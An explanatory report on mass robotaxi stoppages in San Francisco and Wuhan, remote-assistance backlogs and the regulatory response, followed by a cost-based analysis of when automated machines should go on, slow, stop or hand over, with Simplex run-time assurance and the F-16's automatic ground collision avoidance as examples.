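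## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

A machine that requests help from a person needs someone free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis sent more requests than remote staff could answer promptly. Many cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The cause there is much less clear.

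### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut began at 1:09 p.m. on a Saturday, after a fire at a substation, and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it also disrupted mobile phone networks.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. A car may also send a request for a remote worker to confirm its interpretation of the junction. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

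Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

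By then, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three of the cars had directly obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

### What the figures count

City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. The figures from it and from Waymo's own account measure different things.

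| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed | How many crossings needed a reply from remote staff |
| Nearly 1,600 | Stoppages of at least two minutes | How many different cars stopped, and for how long |
| At least 63 | Cases in which people had to retrieve a car | How long each car had been in the way |
| 53 minutes | One wait on Waymo's hotline for emergency services | How long the cars waited for replies |

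The 7,000 must be a count of crossings, because San Francisco has far fewer junctions with traffic lights. City officials cited Waymo data for the number of stoppages, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA's summary instead gives the number of stalled robotaxis as over 1,500. If Waymo had only 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, the range given in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), that can't be right, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

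Some of the stoppages may have been ordinary gridlock, since human drivers can also stand still for two minutes when the traffic lights are out. People had to retrieve cars only about 4% as often as cars stopped, so most of the cars evidently moved off again without anyone coming to them. The 53-minute wait reflects a separate bottleneck, the hotline, which city dispatchers called 31 times that day. Answering the cars' requests for help quickly does not help a firefighter who wants a robotaxi moved.

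Waymo has not provided most of the information missing from the table. In January it refused to give state regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At the March hearing, its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### How a backlog grows

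Remote assistance is advice or confirmation that a distant person gives a vehicle without driving it. At Waymo, an agent answers a request, the car's software decides whether to use the answer, and the agent returns to a shared pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

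That ratio is reasonable if requests are short and rare. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. Waymo sets staffing levels from records of past requests by city and time of day and from projected trips and mileage. This should work for predictable peaks such as a Friday rush hour, but not for sudden events such as a fire at a substation.

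When requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, the backlog grows by the difference:

growth of backlog = requests per minute − answers per minute

Suppose a city has 900 robotaxis and each normally asks for help once every three hours, which makes 5 requests a minute. Ten agents who take a minute per request can answer 10 a minute, so they are busy half the time. In a power cut, each moving car asks once every 45 minutes. That makes 20 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute.

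The growth slows later, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If B cars are waiting, the backlog changes by

dB/dt = (900 − B)/45 − 10

cars per minute.

| Time since the power cut | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 219 | 22 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 331 | 33 minutes |

The backlog eventually levels off at 450 cars, half the fleet. Extra staff help much more before a queue forms than afterwards. With twenty agents from the start, the backlog would stay small, but if the company doubles the staff only after 30 minutes, about 110 cars are still waiting half an hour later.

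These request rates are invented because the real ones are secret. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Judging by Waymo's published numbers, a shortage of agents may not be the whole explanation. If the 7,000 crossings were spread over six hours, there were about 19 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a minute of an agent's time, about 19 agents could have kept up on average. But the requests probably came in bursts, and a confusing junction may take much longer than a minute to assess. Agents must also be certified for each type of request, and the same pool serves other cities.

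In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offers other possible causes, which he calls speculation. He suggests that the cars may have lost their wireless connection, or that their software may have rejected the advice they received. He also suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this last idea best but doesn't rule out the others.

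Sorting the requests matters because robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If five are stuck in a line, helping the first may free them all, but nothing moves if an agent answers the fifth first. A program that treats each car separately can't prioritize the first one, and the longer the line stands, the more cars behind it may need help getting around it.

### Why a threshold that suits one car can fail for a fleet

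It is sensible for a single car to ask for confirmation at a dark junction. Asking takes perhaps 30 seconds and may prevent a collision, so a designer can set a low threshold for it. But the delay stays that short only if the other cars aren't asking at the same time.

On an ordinary day, few robotaxis need help at the same time, because their difficulties are mostly unrelated. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. The fleet then averages 10 requests a minute and exceeds 20 in fewer than one minute in 500, so a company could reasonably plan for 20 agents, each handling one request a minute. If a power cut raises every car's chance to 5%, the average rises to 50, and 20 agents fall behind almost every minute. The threshold for requesting help hasn't changed, but many more cars now reach it at once. This resembles a common-cause fault, except that every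 car may be working as designed.

How long a car stands still after requesting help therefore depends on the queue. With 200 cars ahead of it and 10 answers a minute, it waits 20 minutes. The software could request help only when the car can wait out of the way, for example at the kerb before the junction. It could also limit the wait. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

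Waymo similarly claims in its letter to Markey that a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. A car whose request has gone unanswered for two minutes is in much the same position as one with no connection, so it could use the same fallback. In December, either the cars had no such time limit on unanswered requests or many of them couldn't pull over in the traffic.

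### Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stationary cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police confirmed that many cars had stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move, and that nobody was hurt. They attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure".

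Other details come from less formal sources. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet. The officer said that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. Gioino adds that cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. These may have no hard shoulder to walk along, so stopping there did little to make passengers safe.

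"System failure" could mean a bad software update, a failed server, a lost connection or something else, so it doesn't identify the fault. On 1 April the investigation was still under way and Baidu had not responded to Reuters. Gioino's article of 4 May gives no cause more specific than a "glitch".

The San Francisco cars stopped because of an unusual event outside the fleet, and most of them could drive on once a remote worker answered them. The Wuhan cars apparently stopped because of a fault within Baidu's own system. If that fault disabled the cars themselves, more remote workers would not have helped. If a central server failed, the cars needed a fallback that worked without it. A company can test such a fallback by cutting the connection to a few cars on a closed track and checking whether they still reach the side of the road.

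A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to Bloomberg reporting that Gioino cites. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension limited how many cars the next fault could affect, but it left the existing fleets on the road.

### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo defends the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller power cuts. It blames the stoppages on the size of this one, which affected nearly a third of the city. The 7,000 crossings are fairly good evidence that the cars could handle dark signals, but the evidence would be better if Waymo published how many of them a person had confirmed and how often that person had disagreed with the car.

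Waymo's main remedy is to alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said at the hearing that cars at traffic lights that are out then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also promised to train hotline staff better and to find a way to handle the most urgent problems first. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, accepted responsibility for the communication failures. The city wants more, because its police and firefighters have had to move robotaxis themselves. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives agreed this happens too often, but would not say when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

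Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears earlier, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppage was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The example above supports his view, since the backlog grows fastest at the start. But suspending service doesn't remove the cars, which still have to drop off passengers and cross junctions without working traffic lights to reach a depot. Suspension works best if the company stops accepting rides at once and parks empty cars wherever they can find a space.

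Koopman's distinction between operations and software is also not entirely clear. The rule that made cars ask for confirmation was part of their software, and the number of people available to answer was an operational decision. Either would have been acceptable if Waymo had made enough people available for the rule or designed the cars to ask less often.

He also called the failure "entirely foreseeable" and argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. This is a reasonable demand in San Francisco, where an earthquake could put out traffic lights, cut phone connections and block roads at the same time. A remedy that relies on sending the fleet a message might then fail when the city most needs clear streets.

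### A floor for acceptable stopping places

Smith's main criticism is that even a stop in a live traffic lane may count as a minimal risk condition. He has argued for four years that SAE International's definition needs a minimum standard that a stop has to meet.

He applies the same idea to cars waiting for remote help. He would classify a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the right label, because the car then depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

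Comparing robotaxis with human drivers makes this standard workable. A robotaxi that stops in its lane in gridlock meets the standard, because a human driver would stop there too, but one that stays stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out while other drivers take turns does not. Whether the Wuhan cars met it depends on what had failed, since a car that had only lost its connection could probably still have reached the kerb.

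A floor that required cars to clear the lane in every case would encourage the kind of movement that injured the pedestrian under the Cruise car, so it would need an exception after a collision. To get stopped cars out of the lane, regulators would also have to make permits depend on the new definition, and companies would need enough parking places for hundreds of cars to stop at once.

### The risk of more decisive cars

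Waymo says its update lets the cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively". Removing a person's confirmation saves time but may let through mistakes that the person would have caught. If remote staff had stopped one wrong crossing in every 1,000, for example, removing the check from 7,000 crossings would allow seven wrong crossings. Whether clearing the streets for ambulances justifies those mistakes depends on whether they are awkward pauses or collisions.

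The check is less useful in a known power cut. On an ordinary day, a light that seems dark may be working, with glare or a lorry hiding it from the camera. Suppose a car wrongly sees a dark light at one junction in 10,000, and one light in 5,000 really is dark. Only two-thirds of the lights that seem dark are dark, so it makes sense for the car to ask for confirmation. If the car knows that 90% of the lights in the area are out, the chance that it is right about a light that seems dark rises above 99.99%.

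The message about the power cut should resolve only the car's uncertainty about the traffic light. The car would still need to determine whether a pedestrian is about to cross or a police officer is waving traffic through. The message should also expire promptly when the power returns, because a car still set to treat the lights as dark might misread a faint red one.

In two incidents in November 2026, Waymo cars kept going when they should have stopped. Three entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways until the company could show that they respond safely to such situations.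 Waymo pointed out that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. There is no reported connection with the power-cut update, but a fleet that stops less often will need to recognise more reliably when it must stop.

Human advice can be wrong too. The Markey report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would reject unsafe advice. A person's confirmation therefore reduces risk only if that person has a better view of the situation than the car does, which is doubtful when they are hurrying through a long queue of camera images.

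### Flooded streets

The power-cut update could not prepare the fleet for every event that affects many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, traffic congestion left some cars with flat batteries, and on 18 November water caused problems for the fleet.

Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that at about 10:20 that morning a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, also reports that several of the cars caused traffic jams.

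The cars had reason to be cautious. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater the same morning, and a camera or lidar can hardly measure the depth of muddy water. Stopping short of a flood is a good decision for a single car, but a car that stops in the shallowest lane blocks other traffic. The passenger's car at least kept pulling over, which inconvenienced him but probably left more room for everyone else.

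CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause, which began at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Reducing the fleet was not enough, but it improved on reacting only after cars had stalled, because a smaller fleet sends fewer requests and blocks fewer lanes.

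Waymo acted earlier when the next storm approached. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the mayor announced the pause on the Sunday night, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides. It began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no fixed end, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). This is close to what Koopman had recommended, and it relies on a weather forecast instead of each car's sensors. It doesn't help with power cuts and earthquakes, which come without a forecast, and a city that depended on robotaxis for much of its transport might not be able to do without them during a storm.

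### Rules on stalled robotaxis

California has since revised its rules. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which followed a last round of public comments in early 2026, explains several changes that are relevant to these stoppages.

The rules now define "vehicle immobilization", a term that applies only to cars operating without a driver. They also cover "avoidance areas", which an emergency official marks off by sending an electronic message. The company must then direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out. This could keep robotaxis away from a fire if they can still move and receive instructions. A car already waiting for help inside the area may be unable to leave.

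Failure reporting has also changed. Companies that tested cars with a person at the wheel used to report every "disengagement", each time the automation was switched off, even as a precaution. The DMV concluded that these reports offered little insight into safety. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. The new measure should be more informative, and it removes a reason for companies to discourage cautious takeovers. However, someone still has to decide whether a takeover was precautionary, and the company has an interest in classifying it that way.

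Those reports don't cover driverless cars, so the data on their stoppages depends heavily on what counts as an immobilization. The DMV's explanation refers to "manual intervention", such as a person getting in and driving the car away. If an immobilization requires manual intervention, the rule would have covered the 63 or so retrievals in December but not most of the nearly 1,600 stoppages, which ended without it. A car that blocks a junction for 15 minutes and then drives on might never appear in the data.

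The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The most useful data to require from operators would be how long each car waited for a reply, and where. Regulators could then spot a growing backlog of requests during a small power outage, before a larger outage stopped much of the fleet.

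## Choosing between going on, slowing, stopping and handing over

An alarm is only evidence that a machine may be degraded. Whether the machine should stop also depends on how often such alarms are correct, what problems stopping would cause, and what could happen if it carries on.

### The stopping rule

Let p be the probability that the machine is degraded, given everything its sensors have recorded. Any stop has a cost C even if nothing is wrong, such as lost production or the danger to traffic behind a stationary car. If the machine is degraded, going on causes a further expected harm H. Stopping causes a further expected harm S, because a degraded machine may also stop badly. The expected costs are

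going on: pH
stopping: C + pS

Stopping is better when pH is greater than C + pS. If H is greater than S, this means

p > C / (H − S)

If stopping a degraded machine does at least as much harm as letting it go on, no probability justifies a stop. The same is true if C is greater than H − S, because the threshold is then above 100%.

The table applies the rule to a factory arm in a cage, a robotaxi on an elevated road with no hard shoulder, and a delivery drone in flight. The figures are invented and in euros, with injuries converted into money.

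| Machine and type of stop | C | H | S | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, braking where it is | 50 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Car, stopping in its lane | 2,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 12.5% |
| Drone, switching off its motors | 20,000 | 15,000 | 0 | Never |
| Drone, landing at the nearest clear spot | 200 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2% |

Switching off the drone's motors makes it fall whether or not it is degraded, so C includes all the harm from the fall. Switching them off could still be the right choice if the drone were drifting towards a crowd. With H at 500,000, the threshold would be 4%.

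In the opening example of a rare fault, 0.94% of the monitor's alarms were real. That probability is high enough to justify stopping the arm, but far too low to justify stopping the car. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also raised an alarm, p would rise to about 47%, and the car should stop. The arm's threshold is low on the assumption that a stop is harmless. If workers have to enter the cage after each stop, C must include the danger to them.

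### Slowing down or asking for help

A machine usually has options besides going on and stopping. Every option has a fixed cost and a further harm if the machine is degraded, and the best option has the lowest expected total. Suppose that slowing the car costs €200 and reduces the further harm from €20,000 to €8,000. Asking a person to take over costs €100, but half of the original harm, €10,000, occurs before the person responds. The table gives the expected cost of each option, with the lowest in bold.

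| Option | p = 0.5% | p = 3% | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | **100** | 600 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Hand over | 150 | **400** | 2,100 | 6,100 |
| Slow down | 240 | 440 | **1,800** | 5,000 |
| Stop in the lane | 2,020 | 2,120 | 2,800 | **4,400** |

The car should now stop only if p is above 45%, up from 12.5% when the only alternative was to go on at full speed. A good intermediate option therefore makes most stops unnecessary. The car can also slow down while it waits for an answer. Handing over is worth much less if the person is slow to respond, as many drivers are, or if nobody is free.

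A graded response works best when it removes the reason the degradation is dangerous. If fog lets a car see only 40 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop for any stationary object it sees as long as it stays below 69 km/h. Similarly, an arm with a worn joint can switch to lighter parts, and a drone with an old battery can fly shorter routes.

Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) describes how a robotaxi responds to faults in stages. When a reading deviates too far from normal, the software evaluates the fault and, if necessary, slows the car and stops it safely in a way that suits the road. After a significant fault, the car can't drive itself again until someone has reviewed and cleared it.

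### Entering and leaving a degraded mode

A single threshold makes a machine switch back and forth when its score hovers near the threshold. If a car slows whenever p is above 5% and the estimate wavers between 4% and 6%, the car will keep braking and accelerating. This wears out parts, annoys passengers and confuses other drivers. The usual remedy, called hysteresis, is to set a stricter condition for leaving a degraded mode than for entering it. The car might slow down at 5% and speed up again only after p has stayed below 1% for 30 seconds.

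The degraded mode may hide the fault, so a lower score is not always enough reason to return to full speed. A damaged wheel that shakes the car at 100 km/h may run smoothly at 40 km/h, and the monitor's score would then fall even though the wheel was still damaged. For such faults, the car should return to full speed only after a test or repair that addresses the cause.

### Acting while a safe state is within reach

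Waiting usually brings more evidence, but it can also remove the best fallback. Suppose the car is approaching the last exit before the elevated road, and p is 5%. Taking the exit costs €20 in delay, plus €1,000 in harm if the car is degraded, so the expected cost is €70. Once the car is on the elevated road, its best options have an expected cost of €600. The car should therefore take the exit, even though the same evidence would not justify stopping on the elevated road a minute later.

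If the exit is 20 seconds away and a brake test takes 10, the car should run the test first. If the test takes 30 seconds, the car has to decide without the result. Leaving is better than driving on at full speed whenever p is above about 0.1%. A drone has to make the same kind of decision while it still has enough charge to get home.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds this deadline into a machine's software. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module switches to a simple, thoroughly verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls.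 According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

The decision module can't wait until something has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. A car at speed v that can brake at a rate a is recoverable only if its distance from the wall is at least

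d = v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second, with braking at 5 m/s², the braking distance is 40 metres. The module also has to allow for what the complex controller might do before the next check. If the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second in that time. The simple controller should therefore take over at about 43.2 metres.

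The machine starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can keep it safe. At each check, the module lets the complex controller's next command through only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and keeps the machine safe. This safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can update a neural network without repeating the whole proof.

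Engineers can calculate the set of recoverable states in advance, but this is very difficult for complicated machines. Alternatively, the software can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill or, for an aeroplane, a holding circle. The method for returning a survey robot to its charger works this way. Long simulations are less reliable because small errors in the model grow.

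Simplex largely avoids the need to estimate p, since the module only has to determine whether the fallback would still work. But degradation can change the answer. If worn brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop, and a module still set for 40 will act too late. Always assuming the worst brakes would be safe but trigger many needless takeovers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which engineers certify a collection of recoverable regions in advance and the software uses them to construct one that suits current conditions. The machine still needs a degradation monitor to detect that the brakes are worn.

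### A standard for aircraft

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, applies this idea to drones. It calls the approach run-time assurance and allows a person to act as either the complex controller or the fallback.

Designers set outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, a recovery function takes over. If the aircraft then leaves the outer bounds, the safety system has failed. The gap between the threshold and the bounds must be wide enough to cover every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Suppose a drone must stay 100 metres from a crowd. It flies at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to detect the problem and switch controllers, and brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 30 metres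 before it stops, so with 5 metres for position error, the trigger should be 135 metres from the crowd.

The standard requires designers to restrict the safety system to conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it, and to ensure that failures in the safety system are detected and handled. It recommends, but does not require, an acceptable false-alarm rate and protection against frequent switching. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex controller.

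### The F-16's last-moment takeover

The best evidence that a late automatic takeover can save lives comes from the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Here the complex controller is the pilot, who may faint in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes software that repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the autopilot carries it out and then returns control to the pilot.

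The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false takeover would probably lead pilots to do that. For example, a system that can prevent 98% of crashes would prevent 93% overall if 5% of pilots switched it off. A more cautious system that can prevent 99.9% would prevent only 70% overall if 30% of pilots switched it off.

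To find out when a takeover would be a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded that a takeover is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery is possible. They used time rather than distance because the equivalent distance varies widely with the rate of descent. An aircraft descending at 200 metres per second covers 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres per second covers 30 metres.

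Acting this late also makes the evidence much stronger. An alert pilot would already have pulled up, so one who has not done so probably can't, and p is close to 1. Waiting does little harm because the recovery is still possible. Few other machines have this advantage. The aircraft can rely on a map of the mountains, but a robotaxi has no map of pedestrians who might step out from behind a lorry.

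In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the aircraft's automatic recovery system took over, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A handover request would have been useless because the pilot was unconscious.

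Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. A US Air Force engineer quoted by DefenceTalk counts 34 F-16 crashes into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The record of saves is impressive but doesn't show how often the system failed or took over needlessly. Even if it had succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Some of the pilots might also have recovered without help. Other air forces evidently find the record convincing. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel signed a contract in December 2026 to install the system in its F-16s.

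Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and report that the pilots' trust in the system depended mainly on the lack of false alarms. They also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, which would cancel part of the benefit.

A version for light aircraft shows how much depends on the threshold for taking over. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024) found that the system prevented 98.5% of crashes in more than 60,000 simulated situations. But when they tested it on recorded data from over 8,000 real flights, it would have taken over needlessly in more than 30%, especially near airports. A normal landing can look like a descent into the ground, which is why the F-16's system must not activate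 during landings. If one flight in 100,000 needed rescuing, the light-aircraft version would needlessly interrupt about 30,000 flights for each rescue. The researchers conclude that it needs further tuning.

### Objections to the rule

The rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold p is on. This helps because p is hard to estimate accurately when faults are rare and monitors are often badly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5%, the caged arm should stop whether p is 2% or 20%. The choice is harder for the car. If p could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the best response is uncertain, and slowing down is a sensible compromise because it costs only €80 more than going on at 1% and less than any other option at 30%. Operators can improve their estimates of p by recording what technicians find after each alarm.

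Harms to different people are also hard to compare. A stop on an elevated road may frighten a passenger and endanger the driver behind, while going on may endanger a pedestrian at the next junction. Every threshold implies a comparison between such harms, even if nobody writes it down, though many people would reject putting them all in euros. A designer who sets the car's threshold at 12.5% is treating the harm that a stop avoids as eight times as bad as the stop itself. Stating the ratio at least lets others dispute it. Regulators can also limit the risk to any one bystander, so that savings for thousands of passengers can't justify a serious danger to one pedestrian.

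The monitor and the fallback can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly. A backup copy of the same software would share its design faults, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as common in learned components.

The cost rule can account for an unreliable fallback. Suppose the car's attempt to stop fails 10% of the time, and a failed attempt is as harmful as going on. S then rises from 4,000 to 5,600, and the threshold rises from 12.5% to 13.9%. If the attempt fails 90% of the time, S is 18,400 and stopping is never worthwhile. Testing the fallback regularly is therefore as important as testing the monitor.

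A broken safety system can also cause the accident it should prevent. If the F-16's navigation failed, its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and does not take over if a system it relies on has failed. The pilot then loses its protection while dealing with that failure. Taipei Times (2026) reports that a computer failure may have caused the loss of a Taiwanese F-16V in January 2026, before Taiwan had installed Auto GCAS. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped, depending on which computer failed.

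### Who should set the threshold

An F-16 pilot suffers both the nuisance of a false takeover and the consequences of a crash, so it makes sense that pilots' comfort determined the 1.5-second limit and that pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. With robotaxis, however, much of the risk falls on people other than the company.

Suppose the company pays the full €2,000 cost of stopping on the elevated road but only a fifth of the harm that a stop would avoid. Its most profitable threshold is then 62.5%, five times what it should be, and its cars will carry on when they should stop. If the company still pays a fifth of the harm but only €100 of the cost of a stop, because drivers stuck behind the car bear most of it, its most profitable threshold falls to about 3% and its cars will stop too often. The company's incentives can therefore distort the decision in either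 direction, so telling it to be more cautious may make matters worse.

At Motional, a board of the company's own leaders decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They probably understand the cars better than any outsider, but they also answer for the company's costs. It would be better for the company to estimate p, since it has the data, and for a public regulator to decide how heavily to weigh blocked roads, injuries and deaths. Independent auditors should check the estimates, because a company that wanted fewer stops could report a lower p.

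The regulator could limit how often cars injure people or block traffic, and require companies to show that their fault thresholds keep cars within those limits. It shouldn't set a threshold for every fault itself, because it would struggle to keep up with software updates. Making companies pay for the full harm they cause would also help, but it is not enough for rare disasters, since a company may go out of business before it has paid.
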